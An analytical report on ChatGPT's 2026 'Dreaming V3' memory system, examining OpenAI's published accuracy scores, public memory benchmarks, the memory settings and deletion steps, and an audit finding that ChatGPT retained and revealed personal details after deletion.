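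| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current over time | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

At least two outlets report each score, and their figures agree. The Decoder reports all three recall scores and the first and last preference scores. Those two preference scores match the ones in Rocky's *ChatGPT Memory Gets a Major Upgrade* (2026). The 2025 preference score appears in razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* and in Aesop Academy's summary.

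The 9.4% figure has the weakest support. It comes from AI Tool Briefing and from AI CERTS's *Dreaming V3 Elevates ChatGPT Memory Features For Every User*, and one may have copied it from the other. AI CERTS warns that its content may be AI-generated, and it describes internals, such as "retrieval microservices", that aren't in OpenAI's post. AI Tool Briefing says OpenAI published no 2025 score for time, although The Decoder and others report one. The figure is still plausible, because the saved list had no process for revising old entries and so would do worst on questions about elapsed time.

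The 9.4% score applies only to the questions OpenAI chose, but AI Tool Briefing also treats it as a measure of everyday use and concludes that the old system got changing facts right less than one time in ten. If one in fifty of a user's requests depended on elapsed time, a rise from 9.4% to 75.1% would improve about 13 answers in every thousand.

### How many failures remain

Subtracting each score from 100% gives the failure rate, which better indicates how often users will still have to correct ChatGPT.

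| Test | Failures in 2025 | Failures in 2026 | Reduction, 2024 to 2025 | Reduction, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 32.1% | 17.2% | 45% | 46% |
| Following preferences | 44.7% | 28.7% | 35% | 36% |
| Staying current over time | 47.8% | 24.9% | 47% | 48% |

The failure rate on recall questions fell from 32.1% to 17.2%, a relative drop of about 46%. Roughly one recall question in six still fails, as do a quarter of the questions about time and more than a quarter of those about preferences. At the average failure rate for preferences, a vegetarian who asked for dinner ideas every week would get unsuitable ones about once a month.

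The two right-hand columns are nearly identical, which means Dreaming V3 removed about the same share of the remaining failures as Dreaming V0 had in 2025. V0 had more failures to remove, so it brought the larger gain in points, about three fifths to two thirds of the total improvement since 2024. Recall almost doubled over two years, so AI CERTS is wrong that Dreaming V3 "doubles" accuracy year over year.

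OpenAI's demonstrations can also make the June upgrade look larger than it was, because two of them compare ChatGPT with memory to ChatGPT without any. Before June, Plus and Pro users already had a system that passed about two thirds of the recall questions, and many of them would have received an answer about their own camera.

### Questions, grading and margins of error

OpenAI doesn't say how many questions each test contains, which determines how much of a difference could be chance. Suppose each test had 200 separate questions. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is

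1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

which gives about 5 points either way for the 82.8% and 6.5 for the 67.9%. The gain of 14.9 points would then have a margin of about 8 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 7 to 23. With 2,000 questions, the margin would shrink to less than 3 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement unless the tests were very small, but the size of the gain could be much less certain than a score with a decimal place suggests.

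OpenAI doesn't report where its test questions came from. It could have taken them from real users' chats, had employees write them or had a language model invent both the users and their histories. Invented histories tend to be tidier than real ones, in which people contradict themselves, ask on behalf of a friend and abandon plans without saying so. OpenAI also doesn't report how long the histories were, though it says it built Dreaming V3 for people who use ChatGPT for years. A system that recalls a camera the user mentioned in one of 20 chats may not find it among 2,000.

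It is also unclear whether OpenAI tuned the system using the same questions. OpenAI writes that the model is "rewarded" for a correct response, which may mean only that the answer gets a point, but developers also use the word for feedback during training. If OpenAI trained or adjusted the system on similar examples, the 2026 version would have an advantage in the test that it wouldn't have with a user's own questions.

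Someone or something then had to decide which answers were correct. That is easy when the vegetarian gets a recipe for beef stew, but harder in the camera example, where a reply might name the right camera and housing but recommend the wrong trigger. OpenAI doesn't say whether such a reply would get full, partial or no credit. With thousands of long answers to grade, companies usually use another language model, but OpenAI doesn't say that it did so here.

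Some answers will also pass by luck. A ChatGPT with no memory might well suggest lentil curry to a vegetarian, simply because lentil curry is good for meal prep. OpenAI doesn't report how ChatGPT scores with memory off, so the effect of luck is unknown. If a share *g* of the questions would pass without memory, and memory works for a share *m* of them, then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*.

If *g* were 20%, the preference scores of 31.4% and 71.3% would mean that memory worked for 14% of the questions in 2024 and 64% in 2026. The published scores would then overstate how often memory works but understate how much it has improved.

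All three tests, as OpenAI describes them, reward using memory, but none clearly penalizes using it where it doesn't belong, such as recommending nut-free snacks for a friend because the user has an allergy. A system that brought up the user's profile in every answer could do well on these tests and still be tiresome to use. The research on intrusive and sycophantic answers suggests this is a real risk, but OpenAI has not published a score for it with the nine it did release.

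### How a better model could raise the scores

ChatGPT's language models changed several times between April 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested all three memory systems with the same model or each with the model ChatGPT used at the time. Its statement that it can evaluate how memory "has improved over time" fits either method.

The difference matters because a correct answer requires both a good memory and a model that uses it well. If the right memory reaches the model for 85% of the recall questions, and the model then uses it correctly 80% of the time, the score is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. If a new model uses the memory correctly 97.5% of the time and the memory system stays the same, the score rises to 83%. Those two results are almost exactly OpenAI's recall scores for 2025 and 2026, although memory hasn't improved in this example.

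A better model could also help ChatGPT handle outdated memories. If a stored memory reads "in Singapore from 10 to 17 July" and the date is 20 August, a better model can work out that the user has probably gone home, whereas a weaker one will recommend a restaurant in Singapore. The better model would pass OpenAI's test even if no background process had revised the memory.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of helpful memories, Claude Opus 4.5's and GPT-5.2's scores differed by more than OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 recall scores.

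The Japanese version of the announcement, OpenAI's *ChatGPT メモリ機能のより強固な基盤*, labels the answers without memory "GPT-5.2 Instant" and those with memory "GPT-5.3 Instant", where the English version has "Without memory" and "With memory". These labels aren't good evidence of which models OpenAI tested, because they and a caption beneath the examples are probably left over from a different announcement. The caption compares how long the two models spend explaining their safety limits, which has nothing to do with the examples about cameras and takeout.

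OpenAI could separate the effects of the new memory system and the new model by comparing the old and new versions of each while keeping the other the same. It may have done this internally. Plus and Pro users also received more memory capacity in June, which complicates the comparison further. A system that may store twice as much should recall more even if it selects and revises memories no better than before.

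None of the scores apply to the Free plan. OpenAI says only that the Free version meets its "quality bar", which it doesn't define. AI Tool Briefing said accuracy on the Free plan would come from "the same architecture", but a shared design doesn't guarantee equal results. If the fivefold saving came from making the Free version lighter, that version could score lower, particularly on questions about time.

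### Public tests of long-term memory

Researchers have built tests whose questions and methods anyone can inspect. LongMemEval, a widely used one that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, has 500 questions, each with a long history of chats between a user and an assistant. One or more of those chats contain the facts needed to answer the question, and the rest is mostly unrelated conversation that makes the facts harder to find. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in the standard version and about 1.5 million in a larger version.

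*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) says LongMemEval tests whether an assistant can extract facts, reason about the order of events, update old information and decline to answer when its memory is insufficient. The benchmark also has questions that require combining facts from several chats. Suppose a diver mentions buying two strobes in March and selling one in May. "How many strobes do I have?" tests updating, while "What color is my wetsuit?" tests whether the assistant admits that the diver never told it. As described, OpenAI's three tests include nothing like the wetsuit question, so they don't measure how often Dreaming V3 makes something up.

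In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that commercial assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across sustained interactions. Scores have risen a lot since. Mem0's 2026 system scored above 90 on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts and about time. The standard version of LongMemEval has also become a weaker test of memory systems, because its 115,000 tokens fit in the context window GPT-5 Thinking had in August 2025. A model with a window that large can read the entire history without a memory system.

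BEAM, which Tavakoli and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, was designed to address this problem. It has 2,000 questions about 100 conversations, the longest of which run to 10 million tokens. Tavakoli and colleagues found that even models with context windows of a million tokens struggled as the conversations grew. The Mem0 system that did so well on LongMemEval's updates scored below 40 for resolving contradictions in BEAM's million-token histories. The two tasks differ somewhat, since an update makes clear which fact is newer and a contradiction may not. Still, a high score on one public test evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on another, and the same caution applies to OpenAI's private tests.

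The closest public equivalent to OpenAI's comparison is an experiment in *MindMemOS*, whose consolidation step is also called dreaming. The experiment uses MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that gives a system information in order, one piece at a time, so the system must maintain its memory as it goes. The researchers built a memory, asked questions that depended on resolving conflicting facts, ran the dreaming step and asked again. They also removed the dates from the memories shown to the answering model, so it couldn't resolve a conflict just by choosing the latest entry.

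Dreaming consistently improved accuracy while moving about a fifth of the active memories into an archive. Afterward, the system scored 92% on questions that needed only one fact. Because the system was tested before and after this single step, the improvement can be credited to dreaming with some confidence, unlike the improvement in OpenAI's scores. The result supports the general idea of background consolidation, but it comes from a different system and provides little evidence of how well ChatGPT's version works.

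*Mi-Memory* (2026), a paper on memory for personal assistants, cites two newer benchmarks, a second version of LongMemEval and *From recall to forgetting*, both from 2026.

### Testing ChatGPT from outside

Public benchmarks are hard to run on ChatGPT. Researchers can load a benchmark's chat histories directly into a system like Mem0, but ChatGPT builds its memory inside a user's account. According to AI Tool Briefing, the upgrade doesn't extend to the API, which developers use to run OpenAI's models in their own software. So a tester would have to replay each history in the app, chat by chat, and then wait for a background process whose schedule OpenAI hasn't disclosed. For questions about time, the tester might also have to let actual days pass.

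AI Tool Briefing predicted in June that independent researchers would reproduce OpenAI's results within the next quarter and find somewhat lower scores. The *FORGETMENOT* audit tested ChatGPT in June and July 2026, but it examined which personal details the assistant stored, not how accurately it used them, so it doesn't confirm or contradict the 82.8% figure.

Some users say that memory has become worse for them. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a Pro subscriber who has used ChatGPT daily for more than a year describes the old list as a notebook they controlled and could be confident ChatGPT would use. They say the new system decides what is important and "gets it wrong". The post describes one person's experience and gives no evidence for its title's claim that saving compute caused the problem.

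The complaint is compatible with OpenAI's scores, because an average can rise while some users get worse results. Suppose 30% of recall questions are about facts on the saved list, and the old system answers 95% of those correctly but only 20% of the rest. Its overall score is 42.5%. A new system that answers 83% of both kinds correctly has nearly double the score, but someone who had put everything important on the list would see their own rate fall from 95% to 83%. Separate results for facts that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember would show whether this has happened, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

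AI Tool Briefing suggests a small test users can run themselves, which is to tell ChatGPT about a new project or a changed preference, wait a week and then ask about it indirectly in a new chat. This can reveal a serious problem, but it won't verify OpenAI's numbers. With 20 questions, a system as good as the 2025 version would get about 14 right on average and one as good as Dreaming V3 about 17, a difference that could easily be luck.

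## The memory summary page and the settings around it

Users who find an old job or the wrong city in ChatGPT's memory can usually correct it on the memory summary page (Settings > Personalization > Memory). Other settings control what ChatGPT may remember, and removing a fact completely can involve several of them. Since September 2026, a Privacy Center has linked to these settings for Free, Go, Plus and Pro users. The controls changed several times between June and around 21 October 2026, when OpenAI updated its main help page on memory.

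### What the page shows

The memory summary page gives a prose overview of the user. The image OpenAI published at launch also shows options to correct or dismiss particular details.

OpenAI says the overview may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The company doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive details count as unsuitable, the page could leave out an illness or a debt, which many users would especially want to check.

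OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail. For example, if the summary mentions underwater photography but no equipment, the user can ask which camera and strobes ChatGPT has on record. The model generates this answer the same way as any other, so it may also be incomplete.

### Correcting and deleting

| Action on the page | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Type a change in the text box | ChatGPT updates the summary | The chats, files and emails that contain the old information |
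| Highlight text and correct it | ChatGPT corrects that passage | The same chats, files and emails |
| Select "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The original source |
| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | ChatGPT deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off | All past chats |

Users can also enter new facts and instructions in the text box. For example, a user could write that they have moved to Portland and that ChatGPT should bring up their job search only when asked. Highlighting is more convenient when a single phrase is wrong.

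Neither kind of correction changes the old chat in which the user said they lived in Seattle. OpenAI doesn't say whether the correction takes precedence when dreaming next reads that chat. If Seattle returns to the summary, deleting the chat is more reliable than correcting it again.

OpenAI also tells users to delete individual items from the summary, but the actions it lists don't include a delete button for a single item. Users presumably type a request such as "delete the part about my knee surgery" into the text box.

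OpenAI added a "Delete and turn off memory" command on 12 June, eight days after the launch. It was available to everyone on the web, with mobile to follow. A user who wants a fresh start has to turn memory on again afterward, and ChatGPT may then create new memories from the chats still in their history. OpenAI says the command removes the information "shown in the summary", but doesn't say what happens to remembered details that the summary omits.

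### Sources under an answer

Sources shows what contributed to a particular answer. Suppose ChatGPT leaves seafood places out of its restaurant recommendations, although the user likes seafood. Sources might list a chat from last year in which the user asked about a guest's shellfish allergy. The user can open that chat, delete it or mark it as not relevant. OpenAI doesn't say whether marking a source affects later answers or only records feedback on this one.

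If the source is a saved memory, the user can correct or delete it. Plus and Pro users may also see files from their Library and emails from a connected Gmail account, which they can open from the list.

When OpenAI introduced Sources in May, it warned that the list might not show every factor behind a response and promised to make it more complete. The warning was still on the help page in October. An answer without Sources may have used no memory. Since April, ChatGPT has answered some common questions with a "Fast answer", which doesn't use memory or past chats. Users can turn off Fast answers in the Personalization settings.

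ChatGPT leaves out Sources when someone shares a conversation through a link. The recipient can't see that an answer drew on an email, but can still read any personal details in the answer.

### Turning memory off or returning to the list

Some accounts have a single Memory switch, and others have separate switches for saved memories and chat history. On accounts with two switches, turning off "Reference chat history" schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but doesn't delete the chats themselves or the saved memories. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off chat history, so a user can leave saved memories on without chat history, but not the other way around.

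For accounts with a single Memory switch, OpenAI says that turning it off doesn't delete past chats. OpenAI also doesn't promise that this will delete what ChatGPT has already remembered, although it does promise that for turning off "Reference chat history". "Delete and turn off memory" is therefore the better choice for someone who wants that information gone.

Users can switch to the older system by selecting "Saved memories" on the Memory settings page, and return to the new one by selecting "Try improved memory." Neither choice deletes chats. OpenAI doesn't explain whether corrections to the summary carry over to the saved memories list, or what happens to the summary while the older system is in use.

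Depending on the plan and platform, the list can have search, sorting, automatic prioritization and a version history. Deleting an entry stops ChatGPT from using that saved memory, but the fact remains in the old conversations.

### Keeping a conversation out of memory

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and doesn't create or update memories. Before sending the first message, the user chooses "Personalized" to let ChatGPT use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, or "Unpersonalized" to prevent this. They can't change the setting once the conversation has started.

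In June, temporary chats didn't use memories. On 27 August, OpenAI let users choose whether to personalize them, with "Unpersonalized" as the default. A later OpenAI help page, *Projects in ChatGPT*, describes personalization as on by default and says ChatGPT remembers the user's last choice. A temporary chat may now start with knowledge of the user, so it's worth checking the setting each time.

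Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, even if it began without personalization, and ChatGPT may then use it for memory. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, uploaded files may also enter the Library then. If the user doesn't save the chat, OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If a custom GPT sends data to another company, that company can keep a copy for longer.

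Project-only memory separates a project's chats from all others. A novelist could keep chats about a murderer in one project, so that ChatGPT can use details from one chapter when discussing another without bringing them into unrelated conversations. Willison asked for this kind of separation in May 2025 because he wanted control over which older conversations ChatGPT considered, and he welcomed it when OpenAI introduced it that August.

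Since August 2026, users have also been able to change the setting on an existing project. Switching to project-only memory removes the project's information from the memory ChatGPT uses elsewhere, though this may take a few hours. Shared projects always use project-only memory, so collaborators can't draw on each other's personal memories. Users can't apply project-only memory to every project at once, and no page lists what ChatGPT remembers within a project. To stop ChatGPT from using a particular chat in a project, users have to delete the chat or, where the settings allow, move it to another project.

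Project-only memory also requires memory to be on for the account, so a user who wants continuity within one project but doesn't want a personal profile can't turn memory off. On the personal plans, chats in a project with default memory can contribute to answers outside the project, so putting a chat in a project doesn't by itself keep it separate.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI began rolling out locked chats, which are hidden from the regular history and from search. The user opens a locked chat with a four-digit PIN or the device's authentication. ChatGPT can still use regular memory inside a locked chat, but it doesn't use new messages there to personalize other chats. Locking a chat doesn't remove anything ChatGPT has already remembered. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation, including messages sent while it was locked.

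### Teen accounts

A parent or guardian who links their account to a teenager's can turn "Reference saved memories" on or off for the teen. The setting is on by default where available, although OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* notes that it may be off in some regions. The teen can see the setting but can't change it while the accounts are linked. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, and ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teen does.

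Linking doesn't let the parent read the teen's conversations. OpenAI doesn't mention letting the parent see the teen's memory summary either, so a parent apparently has to decide about memory without seeing what it contains.

A separate switch controls ChatGPT's Health feature. Turning it off disconnects the teen's health data and deletes the synced copy, but existing chats remain, including any in which the teen discussed a diagnosis.

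### Removing an illness completely

Suppose a user told ChatGPT in a chat that they had ulcerative colitis, uploaded a lab report and connected a Gmail account containing a message from their clinic. They now want ChatGPT to have no record of the illness. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless users ask it to, but even if ChatGPT did this, it could still find references to the illness in the chat, the file or the email.

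| Where the illness may be | What the user has to do | Delay OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| The original chat | Delete it | Disappears from view immediately, with permanent deletion within 30 days |
| Other chats that mention it, including archived ones | Delete each one | The same |
| The lab report in Library, or in Space on accounts that have it | Delete the file there | Backups for up to 30 more days, in a passage about Enterprise workspaces |
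| A copy of the report in a project | Delete the file from the project | Permanent deletion within 30 days |
| The clinic's email | Delete it in Gmail or disconnect Gmail from ChatGPT | None |
| Saved memories | Delete the entry | Logs for up to 30 days |
| The memory summary | Delete the item | No fixed period, but updates can take time |
| Custom instructions, if the user mentioned it there | Edit the text | None |

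Deleting the original chat is not enough to remove information, because ChatGPT stores saved memories and Library files separately. Archiving the chat doesn't help, because archived chats stay on the account. OpenAI lists them among the places to clear.

The other chats are the hardest part because the user may have mentioned colitis while asking about recipes, travel insurance or a sick note. Searching for "colitis" should find many of these chats, but locked chats don't appear in search, so the user has to check them separately. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading the clinic's message again, but any chat where ChatGPT already used the message remains until the user deletes it.

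It makes sense to delete the chats, file and email first, and then the item in the summary. Otherwise dreaming might pick up a mention of the illness from one of them and write it back into memory. OpenAI warns of this only for users who turn memory off and on again.

Afterward, the user could ask what ChatGPT knows about their health to see if anything is left. Asking in a regular chat could create a new record of the subject, but a temporary chat set to "Personalized" can read existing memories without adding to them.

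Each deletion starts its own 30-day period. If the user deletes everything on 1 December, the last period should end on 31 December. If they find and delete another chat on 20 December, it may remain on OpenAI's systems until 19 January. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes exceptions for chats that the company must keep longer for security or legal reasons, and for those it has already de-identified and separated from the account. The user can't recover a deleted chat, even through OpenAI's support staff, so they should save anything they need from the lab report or the conversations before deleting them.

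### The summary compared with the old list

The new page is easier to read than the old list of separate items, but it combines many facts into a few paragraphs and may leave some out.

In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objects, "Saved Memories are the database. Memory Summary is the dashboard." The user describes entries that recorded medications, supplements and follow-up dates, and fears that a summary would reduce them to a line about insomnia and sleep medication. Others in the thread say ChatGPT now recalls their saved instructions only partially or not at all. Their requests include a way to pin exact memories so that ChatGPT can't rewrite or merge them.

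OpenAI describes the page as an overview of what ChatGPT remembers, so ChatGPT may still remember details that the summary leaves vague. But the user can't tell from the page whether the medication dates still exist, which they could check with the list.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that a wrong assumption ChatGPT made about a user is the hardest error to see and can affect every later answer, while users can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves. It still recommends leaving dreaming on and reading the summary from time to time.

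OpenAI defends the change by saying that saved memories went stale, whereas dreaming updates memory without the user's help. The old list was also incomplete, because from April 2025 ChatGPT used information from past chats that wasn't on it.

The staleness argument is weaker for fixed rules, such as how ChatGPT should edit a draft, and a summary may blur those rules. Custom instructions are a better place for them now than at launch. One of the forum users complained that the space for custom instructions was too short, and on 15 July OpenAI raised the limit from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on Plus, Pro and its plans for organizations. Rules for one kind of work can also go in a project's instructions, which override custom instructions inside that project.

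A staff member replied in the thread that the summary "is not intended to replace Saved Memories". Yet OpenAI calls the Saved Memories list "legacy" and makes users switch away from improved memory to get it back. The users who objected wanted both at once, and OpenAI doesn't document a way to do that.

### Gemini's memory summary

Google began rolling out a page with the same name for its Gemini chatbot in November 2026. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete* (2026) reports that it is available in English to US users who pay for a Google AI plan. The page sorts what Gemini has learned from chats into categories. Posts on X say these include "Career Projects" and "Travel Gear". Users can correct or remove a detail by asking in ordinary language, such as telling Gemini to drop an old phone number.

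The two pages work much the same way, but Google's also has a Memory history view that shows past changes. OpenAI mentions a version history only for the old saved memories, so a ChatGPT user has no documented way to see how dreaming has rewritten the summary.

The page clearly gives Gemini users more control, since some had complained that they couldn't edit or delete individual memories at all. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, writes that it lets people check "exactly what Gemini knows about you in a single window". That may be an overstatement, because Gemini's summary can omit details, as ChatGPT's can.

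## Whether users can see and delete what ChatGPT remembers

In an audit in June and July 2026, ChatGPT's settings showed only about half of the personal details that the auditors found in its memory. After they deleted every chat and memory, ChatGPT still answered about a quarter of their direct questions correctly. They probably tested the older memory system, and they waited only two days after deleting, so the results are a reason for concern about dreaming but don't measure how it performs.

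### Two invented people and five assistants

Jarin and colleagues opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They left out Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped long-term memory during the study, Grok because it blocked automated visitors, and Mistral because its daily message limit was too low.

The auditors invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, including a ZIP code, a favorite food, a credit score, a surgery date and a history of drug use. Because the people were invented, the auditors knew every right answer. A language model then wrote conversations in which each person revealed these details while getting help with ordinary tasks such as drafting an email or planning expenses. Each person had about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns, some with typos and unfinished sentences. The invented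 users never asked an assistant to remember anything.

A program typed these conversations into each assistant's website. The auditors then examined the accounts, first with everything kept, then with the chats deleted but persistent memory kept, and finally with both deleted. Persistent memory is their term for facts that an assistant stores separately from the chats. Each time, they read the memory page in the settings if there was one, asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, and asked about every attribute by name. They also tried less direct requests. They repeated each test three times, for a total of about 3,800 conversations.

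GPT-4.1 graded the answers by comparing them with the invented details. Its grades matched human labels on 99% of 500 answers, so grading errors can't explain much of the difference between ChatGPT and the other assistants.

### Visible and hidden details

The auditors counted an attribute as stored if it appeared on the memory page or if the assistant gave it correctly when asked directly. With the chats deleted and persistent memory kept, they found that ChatGPT still stored 67 of the 83 attributes (80.7%). The memory page showed 33 of those 67, so a user who read the whole page would have seen 49% of what the auditors found.

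| Assistant | Found in total | Shown on the memory page | Given when asked what it remembers | Given when asked by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 (80.7%) | 33 (39.8%) | 26 (31.3%) | 59 (71.1%) |
| Replika | 49 (59%) | 32 (38.6%) | 35 (42.2%) | 40 (48.2%) |
| Copilot | 33 (39.8%) | 0 | 15 (18.1%) | 29 (34.9%) |
| Gemini | 28 (33.7%) | 0 | 14 (16.9%) | 25 (30.1%) |
| Claude | 26 (31.3%) | 21 (25.3%) | 5 (6.0%) | 21 (25.3%) |

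ChatGPT's page showed more attributes than any other assistant's. It also left out the most among the three assistants that had a page, because ChatGPT stored so many. Claude stored 26 attributes, fewer than half as many as ChatGPT, and showed 21 of them. Gemini and Copilot showed none, although Google has since begun to add a summary page to Gemini.

Jarin and colleagues measured the gap between stored and visible memory by comparing what the five assistants gave when asked by name with what their pages showed. The gap averaged around 20 percentage points. For ChatGPT, it was 31 points, or 41 if the comparison includes everything the auditors found.

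OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but this revealed fewer attributes than the page did. Asking about each attribute by name worked much better. Even so, ChatGPT gave the right value in only 35.0% of its answers to direct questions, and in about half of its answers about the 59 attributes it revealed at least once. A single "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT no longer has the information, so someone checking whether it still has their diagnosis would do better to ask about the diagnosis specifically, and more than once.

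In the test, ChatGPT stored every financial attribute, every life event and 91% of the health information. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks it to, and nobody in these conversations had asked. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT revealed an invented user's drug use even though it didn't appear on the memory page.

OpenAI's design would normally explain some of this gap, since the saved memories list never included what ChatGPT drew from past chats. But the auditors had already deleted the chats by then, so the hidden details must have come from a separate store, from chats that OpenAI's systems hadn't finished deleting, or from guesses.

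Jarin and colleagues also found that text a user pastes in for some other purpose can lead an assistant to store personal details by accident. The share of attributes ChatGPT stored rose only slightly, to 84.3%, because it already stored most of them. Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. In a separate trial, Gemini included remembered details in emails to other people. The auditors didn't run that trial on ChatGPT because, in their tests, only Gemini sent the emails on its own.

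### What remained after deletion

To test deletion, the auditors deleted all of ChatGPT's chats, cleared its saved memories, waited 48 hours and repeated their questions. The table shows how often the assistants gave the right value when asked for it by name.

| Assistant | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
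| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |

If the auditors asked both accounts all 83 questions three times, ChatGPT gave about 500 answers after the deletion, and roughly 130 were correct. The details it revealed included ulcerative colitis, estrangement from parents, an approved H-1B work visa and drug use. Jarin and colleagues point out that such disclosures matter when several people use one account. For example, a user might clear everything before letting a relative use ChatGPT, and the relative could still learn about the user's illness.

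Jarin and colleagues conclude that complete deletion "substantially reduces leakage". That is true of Claude and Gemini, but on direct questions ChatGPT's leakage rate fell by only about a quarter and Copilot's hardly changed. Deletion made more difference on less direct requests, where ChatGPT's rate fell from 18.2% to 6.4%. Gemini's deletion wasn't quite perfect, since it still gave the right value 2.9% of the time on those requests. Claude's rate of 0.6% is small enough to be a grading error.

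The test measures what an assistant reveals, which may differ from what the company has kept. Google could still hold the data behind Gemini's 0%, and an outside auditor would have no way to tell.

### Which memory system the auditors tested

Jarin and colleagues never state which version of ChatGPT's memory their accounts had, but it seems to have been the older one. In an appendix, they describe deleting memories with the "delete all" option under saved memories, which belongs to the older list. The new system instead has a memory summary with its own "Delete and turn off memory" command, and they mention neither.

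The dates also make it likely that the auditors' free accounts started the study on the older system. OpenAI was still rolling out dreaming on 12 June, so the accounts could have received it at any point during the study, or not at all. If an account switched partway through, emptying the old list might have left the new memory state unchanged, which would explain some of the correct answers after deletion.

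The older system could also have kept information outside the list. Free users already had a light form of chat history, and the auditors don't report turning off "Reference chat history", a step that would have scheduled that information for deletion. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether deleting the chats themselves also removes what ChatGPT has already drawn from them. Most people would expect it to, and they probably wouldn't turn off the setting as well.

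It is therefore unclear how much of a user's memory the new summary reveals. It covers information from chats that the old list never contained, but in less detail. Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026 the summary had replaced the old entries as the default, and that users can't see specific entries unless they change the default. An audit of the new system would have to check whether each detail can be read from the summary, including details it mentions only vaguely.

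### Waiting times and guesses

The auditors waited only 48 hours, but OpenAI allows itself 30 days to delete chats permanently, so their result doesn't show that ChatGPT keeps deleted information indefinitely. Asking again after 31 days would have been more informative.

The 30-day limit is only a partial defense, though, because it covers how long data stays on OpenAI's systems, not whether ChatGPT uses it in answers. OpenAI's help page says that deleting a saved memory "prevents it from being used in future personalization" and gives no specific waiting period. Claude and Gemini, meanwhile, revealed almost none of the deleted information after two days.

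Some of ChatGPT's correct answers could have been guesses. The auditors reduced this risk by choosing unusual values, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, but attributes like gender and marital status have only a few likely values. The auditors don't report asking the same questions on an account that had never received the information, which would have shown how often ChatGPT guesses correctly.

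Guessing could inflate the count of stored attributes more than the rate of correct answers. The auditors asked each question three times and counted an attribute as stored if at least one answer was correct. Three independent guesses, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, would include at least one correct answer 58% of the time. Some of the 34 attributes missing from ChatGPT's memory page may therefore never have been in its memory.

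Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the results. Claude and Gemini received the same questions after deletion and almost never answered correctly, although they may be less willing to guess. Ulcerative colitis and an H-1B approval are also hard to guess. The auditors had a separate label for invented values. The number of ChatGPT's answers with that label would help settle the question, but the auditors don't report it.

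The test conversations could also have affected the results. When ChatGPT reveals a detail, its answer becomes part of a new chat, which ChatGPT may use later. If the auditors kept those chats between repetitions, a detail that survived once could have reappeared in the next two. This would raise the 26.7% figure, but it wouldn't explain how the detail survived the first time.

### Two accounts and a changing product

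Jarin and colleagues acknowledge that two invented people are a small sample. They report only the average for the two, so deletion could have worked well on one account and mostly failed on the other. They also tested only free accounts, while Plus and Pro users have a larger memory that draws on more of their history.

ChatGPT changed during the study. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, its most-used model, on 24 June. On 6 July it replaced the smaller model that takes over when users reach their limit, and reported that the new one was better at personalization. Usage limits forced the auditors to spread about 400 hours of testing over two months, so they may have tested different conditions with different models.

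On average, ChatGPT withheld the requested detail in 77.3% of its answers when the auditors had kept everything, but in only 59.3% after they deleted the chats. Deleting chats shouldn't make ChatGPT reveal more, so this result suggests that something besides the memory settings varied. The 18-point difference is larger than the drop from 35.0% to 26.7% on direct questions, which makes it hard to be sure how much deletion helped.

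The exact percentages could easily change if the study were repeated. The finding that ChatGPT revealed much more than Claude or Gemini after deletion is more reliable, because the difference is so large.

### How users see their control over memory

The phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's memory documentation, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A screenshot Dash and colleagues took in January 2026 shows the phrase introducing a list of options, including reviewing saved memories and asking ChatGPT what it remembered.

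The users Chen and colleagues interviewed wanted more control than that, and asked for memory to be more visible and easier to access. They thought that, unlike human memory, it was detailed, accurate and unemotional, and never forgot. The audit suggests they were partly wrong about accuracy, or at least about recall, since ChatGPT often failed to produce details it had given on another occasion, but they had more reason to worry that it doesn't forget.

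Chen and colleagues presented their study in April 2026, before the new system existed, so their interviewees were asking for more visibility when the settings still listed individual memories. Jarin and colleagues cite the study and a Reddit post as sources for user reports that some memories survived deletion or were missing from the visible list.

Some people assume deletion is never complete. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) interviewed users of AI companions, one of whom was sure the provider would "keep a copy on their side of things". Others felt more in control, especially over how their companion saw them. One said they were more careful about what they told ChatGPT, which they thought of as a "very intelligent box", than what they told their companion.

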